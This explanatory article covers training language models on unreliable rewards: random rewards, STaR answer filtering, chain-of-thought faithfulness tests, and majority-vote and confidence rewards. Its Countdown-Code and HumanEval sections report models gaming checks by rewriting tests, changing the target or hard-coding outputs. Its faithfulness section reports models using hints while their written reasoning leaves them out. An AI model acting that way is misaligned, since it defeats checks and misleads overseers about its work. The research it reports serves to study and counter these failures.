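A verifier that ignores the response has a J of zero, so training on it should not push the model in any consistent direction. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by using a coin flip to decide the reward for each response. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the same model was trained on correct answers.

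### Five rewards and ten models

The model scored 49.4% before this training. Shao and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 300 steps on a separate set of problems and changed only the rule for assigning rewards.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
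| Deliberately wrong | it matches a wrong answer that won such a vote | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains an answer box with something in it | +13.8 |

The random reward took longer to raise the score than the other rewards did, but the probability of a response being rewarded hardly mattered. The score still rose by 15 to 20 points when each response had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward. The policy wrote 1,024 responses in each round of sampling, so on average only about one of them received a reward. When no response could receive a reward, the model did not change.

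The gain from rewarding wrong answers is a little less strange. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers are close to the right one, so matching them takes mostly sound reasoning. A response also has to contain a readable answer to match at all, so the reward is partly for formatting.

In other model families, Llama and OLMo2, the random, format and wrong-answer rewards mostly produced small gains or losses. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison and also found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

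The coin rewarded many correct responses because the model already solved about half the problems, but this should not explain the higher scores. In a group of 16 with eight correct responses, a fair coin rewards four correct and four wrong ones on average, and GRPO penalises the other four of each, so the rewards and penalties should cancel.

### How clipping can turn noise into a push

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the part of GRPO that limits the size of each step. After the policy writes a batch of responses, training makes several updates on that batch (eight in this experiment) before the policy writes a new one. For each token, let R be its current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. If A is the response's advantage, the token contributes

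$$\min\left(R\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(R,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\right)$$

to the quantity that training maximizes. The clip function replaces any R below 0.8 with 0.8 and any R above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a rewarded token has become more than 20% likelier, raising R further adds nothing, so the token gets no further push up. Once a penalised token has become more than 20% less likely, it gets no further push down.

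With a random reward, the advantage A is positive or negative regardless of the token, and it averages zero. The average update to a token's probability then depends only on how far that probability has already moved.

| Current probability of the token | Push if rewarded | Push if penalised | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 times the old one | up | none | up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one | up | down | none |
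| Above 1.2 times the old one | none | down | down |

By itself, this only pulls the policy back towards where it was. The bias towards likely tokens arises because the width of the band is proportional to the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit, and any average push it receives is upward. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a band from 0.016 to 0.024, so a rise of more than 0.4 percentage points triggers a push back down. Shao and colleagues hypothesise that, over many updates, this concentrates probability on whatever the model already tended to write.

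Their measurements fit the hypothesis. The average probability of the model's tokens rose during training on random rewards with clipping, but stayed roughly constant without it. They removed clipping either by deleting it from the code or by changing the batch sizes so that each batch received a single update, which keeps R at 1 so that the limits never apply. On average, neither kind of run improved the score.

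This evidence has two weaknesses. The runs with a single update per batch made only one-eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. When Shao and colleagues deleted clipping from the code, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. Clipping may make the improvement reliable, but these runs show that a model can improve without it.

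### The habit that training amplified

One prominent habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python. Before training, 65% of its responses on MATH-500 contained code followed by output the model had made up. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%.

The habit of writing code also explains some of the differences between models. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right only 21% of the time with code, compared with 40% without it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote no code. Making each model's existing habit more common would not help either of them.

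Shao and colleagues also induced the habit directly by making models begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python". Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. They then trained models with a reward for any response containing the word "python", and the Qwen2.5-Math models improved. Egashira and colleagues' "python" trigger had ruined a different Qwen model's accuracy on decimal sums. Reinforcing code had opposite effects because code accompanied right answers in Shao's setting and invented numbers in Egashira's.

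The increase in code explains only part of the gain. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, the increase would have lifted the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, less than half of the 21.4-point gain. Shao and colleagues also ran a version of the training in which a response containing "python" could never earn a reward. The format reward then stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. Avoiding repetition may also have helped. Rewarding any response that did not repeat the same string more than ten times improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for the others.

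The untrained model's score depended on the text around each question. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text in front of each question, the untrained model scored 68.8%, only two points below its score after training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template, the fixed wrapping that marks a text as a conversation, lowered the untrained model's score considerably. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the model could already do without the template.

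### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu and colleagues propose that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's original training text. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% word for word for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it completed none of the questions word for word and answered 2% correctly.

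The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) allows a useful comparison between its 2024 and 2025 questions, because the 2025 questions appeared after the models in Shao and colleagues' study. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 ones. Random rewards raised its score on the 2024 examination by 10.2 points. On the 2025 examination, rewards not based on the correct answer changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards based on the correct answer did clearly better. Each examination has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

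Leaked questions therefore make MATH-500 a poor test of this model, but they do not prove that training worked by retrieving stored answers. Shao and colleagues report that the model was just as accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have managed with memorised answers alone. When they retold the problems as different stories, the model stopped using code. They suspect that its original training text contained many worked solutions in code, so it may have learned a method for familiar kinds of problem as well as particular answers.

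To test their explanation on questions that could not have leaked, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions at random. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage caused the earlier gains. However, the experiment does not isolate leakage, because long arithmetic and MATH-500 also call for different methods. A habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for adding and dividing awkward numbers, so the result could also be consistent with the clipping explanation.

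### Where the dispute stands

The leakage and clipping explanations are compatible, because clipping might be how a random reward brings out what the model had stored through leakage. A third possibility is that a strong enough model gains from noisy updates for some other reason. Wu and colleagues reject this because random rewards failed on their clean arithmetic problems, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that neither leakage nor clipping is enough to explain the gains.

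Chen and colleagues derive a bound on how much clipping can contribute to an update, and conclude that under random rewards it provides no meaningful learning signal. They agree that it makes the policy more predictable. In their analysis, clipping lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different responses:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

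However, lower entropy alone did not improve accuracy. This partly agrees with Shao and colleagues, who also say that concentrating probability helps only when the model's favoured habits are good ones. The two groups disagree more sharply about which models benefit. Chen and colleagues report similar gains in Llama and in QwQ, another family of reasoning models, and explain them with a model of how the reward departs from the truth. Leakage is a weak explanation for Llama's gains, because Llama could reconstruct little of MATH-500. But some of their models were distilled, meaning trained on the output of a stronger model, so their Llama results may not contradict the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues also relied mainly on MATH-500.

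Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. They attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches a Qwen model for the layers that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. It treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a question the model solved by switching to code would also count as leaked.

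The original version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the explanation and stated that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". This second claim is better supported than the clipping explanation. The placeholder text and the results on newer questions both suggest that random rewards taught the model little mathematics, whichever mechanism raised its score.

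### Controls for training without an answer key

Suppose a developer trains a model on a new signal for medical advice, and its score on a medical benchmark rises by 20 points. The Qwen results show that the increase alone is no evidence that the signal measured the quality of the advice. Training may have amplified a habit the model already had. In mathematics, that habit was writing code, which happened to go with correct answers. In medical advice, it could be listing every possible warning, and on a moral question, it could be favoring the viewpoint the model already expressed most often. Without an answer key, it is hard to check whether the habit is a good one.

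The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training a second copy of the model on an uninformative reward as a control. True rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, but that was only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, and the format reward did worse than the random one. These differences are only rough estimates of what each signal contributed, because runs vary with the random seed. The control should use several seeds and the same number of updates as the main run.

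The paper also recommends testing several model families. Shao and colleagues tried two published training methods, one based on majority votes and the other on a single labelled example, on their ten models. Both methods worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on the others. Similar results on two Qwen models are weak evidence that a method works generally, because the two share much of their original training text.

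Tests should be newer than the model. Forecasting provides new tests continually, as the outcomes of events become known. New questions are easy to write in medicine or law, but somebody still has to grade the answers. For older tests, a developer can cut the questions short, as Wu and colleagues did, and see whether the model completes them.

A fair comparison also requires trying several prompts on the untrained model and giving it as many attempts as the trained one. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that several widely cited gains shrank or disappeared under matched conditions. They also recommend tracking how often a model declines to answer. In one comparison on factual questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with RL left 103 questions unanswered, while an ordinary instruction-tuned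 model of the same size left 1,136. On the questions that both attempted, the RL-trained model was right 10.0% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 12.5%.

A reward signal can beat the random control and still be biased. A judge that scores long answers higher gives a consistent reward, so training on its scores will probably beat training on random rewards on any test that the same judge grades. The test needs a grader that does not share the judge's bias.

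## Keeping the reasoning that reached the accepted answer: the Self-Taught Reasoner

Even a fully correct answer key can accept bad reasoning, because it checks only the final answer. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) trains a model on its own reasoning traces, using only that check to select them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented STaR as, to their knowledge, the first method for a pre-trained language model to improve itself repeatedly using its own text. Developers now apply the same filter to the output of much stronger models.

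### The loop and the hint

STaR starts with a large set of questions and answers and about ten worked examples. The model sees the examples and then writes a reasoning trace and an answer for every question. The developers discard each trace whose answer does not match the key and fine-tune the model on the rest. The improved model then attempts the questions again, and the process repeats until accuracy stops rising. To avoid overfitting, the developers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model in each round.

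A question the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, so the loop eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they called rationalization. For each question the model got wrong, they marked the correct option in the prompt and asked for a trace leading to it. They then removed the mark and added the trace to the training data, as if the model had reached the answer unaided. When asked what would easily hide a snake, with "thick forest" marked, the model wrote only that the answer must be something that would hide a snake, and that the answer was thick forest.

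They tested the method on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without traces | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

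A GPT-3 model 30 times larger, fine-tuned on the answers alone, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. Rationalization helped most with adding long numbers, where a single round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. The GSM8K scores are far below those of the later *Tulu 3* models.

Many later methods build on STaR. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), V-STaR also learns from the wrong solutions by using them to train a verifier, and Quiet-STaR has the model write short thoughts as it predicts each token. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes a similar way to teach general strategies for reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026) compares its method mainly with STaR, and reports that STaR often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

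The filter is most common today in rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on the best of many samples per question, and in distillation, where a stronger reasoning model writes the traces.

### How much bad reasoning gets through

Suppose 40% of a model's traces are sound and reach the right answer 95% of the time. The other 60% are unsound, and on questions with four options they reach the right answer 25% of the time by luck. Out of 1,000 traces, the filter keeps 380 sound ones and 150 unsound ones, so unsound traces make up 28% of the training data. With two options, the filter keeps 300 unsound traces, and their share rises to 44%. If the answer is a number that unsound traces reach only 1% of the time, their share is under 2%.

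In general, let s be the share of sound traces before filtering, a the probability that a sound trace reaches the accepted answer, and g the same probability for an unsound trace. Then

$$\frac{\text{sound traces kept}}{\text{unsound traces kept}} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{a}{g}$$

The ratio a/g is 3.8 in the example with four options and 1.9 with two. If the fine-tuned model reproduced the kept mixture exactly, a second round would lower the unsound share to 9% with four options and 29% with two. Repeated filtering lowers the unsound share as long as unsound traces reach the accepted answer less often than sound ones. The share stays the same if they reach it equally often and rises if they reach it more often.

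Zelikman and colleagues warn that questions with only two options yield many poor traces, because a model can easily reach the right answer by luck. They leave open how to filter these traces out. Even with five options, as in CommonsenseQA, simple shortcuts such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question are right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The more answers a model samples for a question, the more likely it is to reach the right one by luck. A model guessing at random on a four-option question will be right at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling with more randomness as an alternative to rationalization, but this led to many more right answers reached through wrong reasoning. On addition problems, the model's written steps became meaningless and it stopped improving.

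Rationalization can weaken the filter further, because a model that already has the answer can attach it to almost any trace. This was less of a problem for addition, where mistakes in the working still tended to produce a wrong total, which may be part of why rationalization helped so much there. On CommonsenseQA, the format didn't require the answer to follow from the argument. Rationalized traces made up about a tenth of the final training set, and Zelikman and colleagues thought many early ones looked more like filling in a template than reasoning.

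Some runs also included marked answers during fine-tuning, and the model learned that the marked option was always right. One question asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued that people wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", which was the marked option. The filter would keep this trace even though its argument supports "airport", which is arguably the better answer.

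### When the key favours one side

Suppose the answer key favors one side on contested questions, so that the accepted answer is "yes" for 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with good arguments on both sides. If a model argues for "yes" half the time, whatever the question, filtering would leave 350 arguments for "yes" and 150 for "no". The training data would then be 70% "yes", although nobody has compared the arguments.

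If the fine-tuned model then argues for "yes" 70% of the time, and nothing in a question reveals the key's answer, the next round keeps 490 arguments for "yes" and 90 for "no". The share for "yes" is then 84%, compared with 70% in the key. Rationalization would keep the share at 70%, because every question would supply one trace, but the model would have to write hundreds of arguments for answers it had been given.

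Zelikman and colleagues recognised that STaR amplifies whatever reasoning leads to the accepted answers, so training will strengthen any bias that helps to match the key. They expected rationalization to make this worse by drawing out biased answers that the model would not have given on its own. CommonsenseQA has known biases, including gender bias. In a few questions that mentioned a woman but did not depend on her gender, the model's reasoning made no use of it. The researchers found this encouraging and called for a much fuller study.

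### How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

Correct answers often come with flawed reasoning, even in mathematics, where the answer is usually a number or an expression and luck should rarely help. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked language models' solutions to 146 olympiad problems that require a final answer. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those (49.6%) had sound reasoning behind them.

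These figures also give an estimate of a/g. All 58 sound solutions reached the right answer, as did 59 of the 88 flawed ones, or 67%. The ratio is therefore about 1.5, which is worse than in the example with two options. An answer filter would have kept slightly more flawed solutions than sound ones.

How serious this is depends on what counts as a flaw, since under strict olympiad standards an incomplete argument fails. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the flaws in more detail. Four annotators examined correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on outcome rewards and sorted the flaws into six types.

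| Flaw in a solution with the right answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Skips a necessary condition, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero | 34 |
| Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Jumps to the right expression with nothing leading to it | 21 |
| Assumes something unproven that happens to hold | 18 |
| Makes an error that does not affect the answer | 15 |

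Unexplained jumps, which Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, are harder to defend as training data than skipped conditions. One problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation for every positive integer. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It checked that pair only for n = 1 and, after another miscalculation, declared it the only solution. An answer filter would keep this reasoning because the final answer is correct.

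To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems. They included it for 83% of the problems on which the model had written a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw. Having the right answer among 64 candidates shows only weak knowledge, but these rates are well above chance. On the AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

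Mang and colleagues think the model memorised some of these answers during its original training. That would undermine the assumption that unsound traces reach the correct answer only by luck. If a model can recall the answer, an unsound trace is about as likely to end correctly as a sound one, however many possible answers there are.

Larger models also produced flawed solutions with right answers. On 32 questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers came from flawed solutions, compared with 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Mang and colleagues had picked these questions because the small model's solutions were flawed every time it got the right answer, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower. Their remedy was to grade the steps of each solution, which requires a grader that can recognise a bad step.

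### When the written reasoning is not what produced the answer

A trace can be logically sound and still have played no part in producing the answer. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that a model might choose an answer immediately and then write a justification for it. Its answers could then be biased even if its traces show no bias. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer.

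In the usual test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this design to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who added misleading cues to prompts and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

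*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which are trained with RL to write long traces, mentioned such cues more often than ordinary models did, though the rate varied widely between types of cue. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which Young describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

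Young extended that test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to the user's opinion (53.9%).

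These percentages depend on how the traces are classified. Young classified the same 10,276 traces in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, with almost no agreement between some classifiers on hints about the user's opinion. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, though a short final answer also has less room to mention a hint.

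*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what the test measures, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, if a hint led a model to notice a valid argument, a trace that gave only the argument could still be an honest account of its reasoning. Evidence from inside the model avoids this objection. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment that read models' internal activations and found that the models sometimes fixed on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it. Zelikman and colleagues had imagined this in 2022.

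Rewarding the outcome does little to correct this. Young reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that RL on outcomes made traces only modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. A developer who searches the kept traces for signs of bias could therefore find none, even if a bias determined many of the answers.

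### Hacking inherited from another model's traces

Distillation adds another risk, because the model that writes the traces may cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task to study this. A model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives a file for its solution and a file with the test, and it may edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. A response that earns only the proxy reward counts as hacking.

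OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 traces for this task. When it could not find a solution, it occasionally rewrote the test so that any answer would pass. Khalifa and colleagues followed common practice and kept the 15,599 traces that passed the test, about 1.2% of which contained hacking. The filter could not remove any hacks, because a trace counts as a hack only if it passes the test. It could remove sound attempts that failed, so it slightly favoured the hacks.

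Khalifa and colleagues first ran RL on eight models without fine-tuning them on the kept traces. Two learned to hack, and the other six improved at the actual task. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on the traces and ran RL again. Two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began hacking within 100 steps. Their hacking rates reached 80% to 90% during training, and their true reward fell. The other four hacked little or not at all.

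The models also inherited o4-mini's method of cheating. After fine-tuning and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through RL alone, changed the problem instead. When it could not make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it replaced the target with 175, which it could make.

Some of the resistance disappeared when more of the traces contained hacking. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 traces, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained hacking. Llama-3.2-3B had hacked less than 20% of the time after training on the original traces, but it reached about 80% with all three mixtures, more slowly at 5%. The other two models ended up hacking less at 5% than at 10% or 20%.

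The behaviour also spread to tasks where the trained trick was of no use. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, Khalifa and colleagues measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rose from 3% before any training to 38% after fine-tuning and RL. They used a language model to label solutions as cheating, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

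Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward to filter out hacking traces before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then repeated the same RL. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried. Prompts that told the model not to alter the test also reduced hacking, but they lowered the true reward to about 0.4, or to zero with stricter wording. Reducing the reward for detected hacks preserved honest performance better than the prompts did, and in this task it required only a program that detects changes to the files.

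*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task to test a remedy that does not require clean data. Hacking appeared in 10% of the demonstrations, and a model trained with RL on the proxy reward alone soon learned the exploit. Adding a second reward, learned from the demonstrations, kept hacking minimal and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on the true reward. The paper does not claim that this always works, and the method needs demonstrations that contain good behaviour.

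Filtering on the true reward requires an exact check of every trace, which is easy for arithmetic but not possible for most medical advice or any moral question. For questions without an answer key, Zelikman and colleagues suggested using the model's own majority answer instead.

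## The model's own majority vote and confidence as the answer key

Developers without an answer key can still compare a model's answers with each other. If 40 of 64 attempts at a problem end in the same number, that number is probably a better guess than the result of a single attempt. Some developers now train models to give the majority answer. Others reward a model for being confident in the words it writes, which doesn't require an answer that a program can extract. Both rewards can reinforce the model's most common mistakes.

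### Training on the vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a benchmark without using the answers, a method they named Test-Time Reinforcement Learning. For each question, the policy writes N responses, and a program extracts their final answers, a₁ to a_N. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label â, and each response that matches it earns a reward of 1:

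$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

Here **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The main experiments set N to 64 and used 32 of the responses for a GRPO update. The updated model then answered the questions again, and a new vote replaced the old labels, so the labels could improve along with the model. Training made 80 passes through the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and 10 passes through MATH-500.

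The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after training. AMC is another mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
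| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model went from about 4 right answers out of 30 to about 12. Leaked questions may explain some of the Qwen models' gains, but probably not Llama-3.1-8B's 15.1-point gain on MATH-500.

Part of the improvement seems to have little to do with the labels. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, a strangely small difference. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut the average to 624. Many of the earlier responses had probably reached the limit before giving an answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the same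 model on AIME questions alone raised its MATH-500 score to 65.5%. That increase is most of the gain it got from training on MATH-500 itself, which suggests that the model mainly learned general habits, such as finishing its answer.

Developers could also leave the model untrained and take a vote among several attempts at each question. Zuo and colleagues found that single attempts by the trained 7-billion-parameter model beat a vote among 64 attempts by the untrained one on every benchmark they compared. For the smaller model, Liao and colleagues found that a vote among 16 attempts by the untrained model scored higher than the trained model on AIME 2024 (19.2% against 15.8%) but lower on MATH-500 (65.0% against 73.0%). The vote used about 37 times as many tokens per question.

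### How a wrong label can give mostly right rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those a correct answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". Suppose two of ten responses answer 7, the other eight give eight different answers, and all ten are wrong. The vote makes 7 the label. The two responses that answer 7 are wrongly rewarded, but the other eight correctly get nothing, so eight of the ten rewards are right.

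The effect depends on wrong answers differing from one another. On AIME 2024, the untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses. The reported figures imply that, on questions with a wrong label, only about one reward in eight was wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong responses agree. If the right answer is yes and six of ten responses say no, the six wrong responses get a reward of 1 and the four right ones get 0, so every reward is wrong.

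Even with a reward accuracy of 92%, training can still push the model towards wrong answers, because GRPO gives some rewards more weight than others. In the example with ten wrong responses, a correct key would have given every response 0 and caused no update. With the vote as the key, the two responses that say 7 each have an advantage of +2.0 and the other eight each have −0.5. The update therefore pushes the model towards 7, even though eight of the ten rewards are right. Like a wrong entry in an answer key, a wrong vote makes J negative for that question.

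Zuo and colleagues also argue that RL tolerates inaccurate rewards. The experiments with planted errors support this for random errors, but a wrong vote is a systematic error that can recur every time the question comes up. More likely, the questions with correct votes, together with the general habits, helped the model more than the questions with wrong votes hurt it.

Scattered answers also provide less protection as training continues, because the model settles on one answer per question and fewer responses differ from the label. Once every response matches the label, the rewards for that question are either all right or all wrong, and reward accuracy can be no higher than label accuracy. In the AIME run, reward accuracy stayed above 75% while label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, so the model had not reached that point.

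### More samples make a wrong majority more certain

Taking more samples improves the vote only if the right answer is already the one the model gives most often. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the vote's errors into two parts. Population-majority bias means that the answer the model would give most often in unlimited samples is wrong. Finite-rollout variation means that the most common answer in the actual samples differs from that answer.

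For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled winner differs from the population majority. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V, \qquad V \le e^{-2m\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

where m is the number of samples and ρ is the probability that a single response is right. If B is 0, the vote is wrong with probability V, which shrinks as m grows. If B is 1, it is wrong with probability 1 − V, which approaches certainty.

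Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time. The bound implies that a majority vote among 64 samples is wrong at least 72% of the time, and a vote among 256 samples at least 99% of the time. The bound is loose, and the true figure for 64 samples is about 95%. For this question, the vote is a much worse answer key than a single random sample, which is wrong only 60% of the time.

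When many answers are possible, the right one can win with much less than half of the vote. For example, 20% is enough if no wrong answer gets more than 10%. Majority voting is therefore safer for problems with numerical answers than for multiple-choice questions, which may be one reason for the small gains on GPQA. Liao and colleagues also found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rose sharply on harder benchmarks.

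In the statistical terms used earlier, population-majority bias is b and finite-rollout variation is the noise. We can't detect b from the samples, because 90% agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as 90% agreement on a right one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* therefore proposes a method that addresses only the noise, by making smaller updates when the vote is close. The method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. *TTVS* (2026) uses the same reward as Zuo and colleagues and calls it "robust", but the reward is robust to the noise and not to a wrong majority.

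### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

A vote requires answers that a program can extract and compare. Confidence rewards use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes. Two common ones are self-certainty and negative entropy:

$$r_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\left(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right), \qquad r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} H\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

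Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, U is a distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and H is entropy. Self-certainty measures how far the model's distribution is from U. If the vocabulary had only two tokens and the model gave each 50%, self-certainty would be 0 and the entropy reward −0.69. At 90% and 10%, they would rise to 0.51 and −0.33. Both rewards increase when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, whether or not those tokens belong to a correct answer.

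In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared self-certainty with the majority vote on three Qwen models. The figures are average accuracies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | Untrained | Self-certainty | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.5% | 28.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.9% | 37.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6% | 52.1% | 58.2% |

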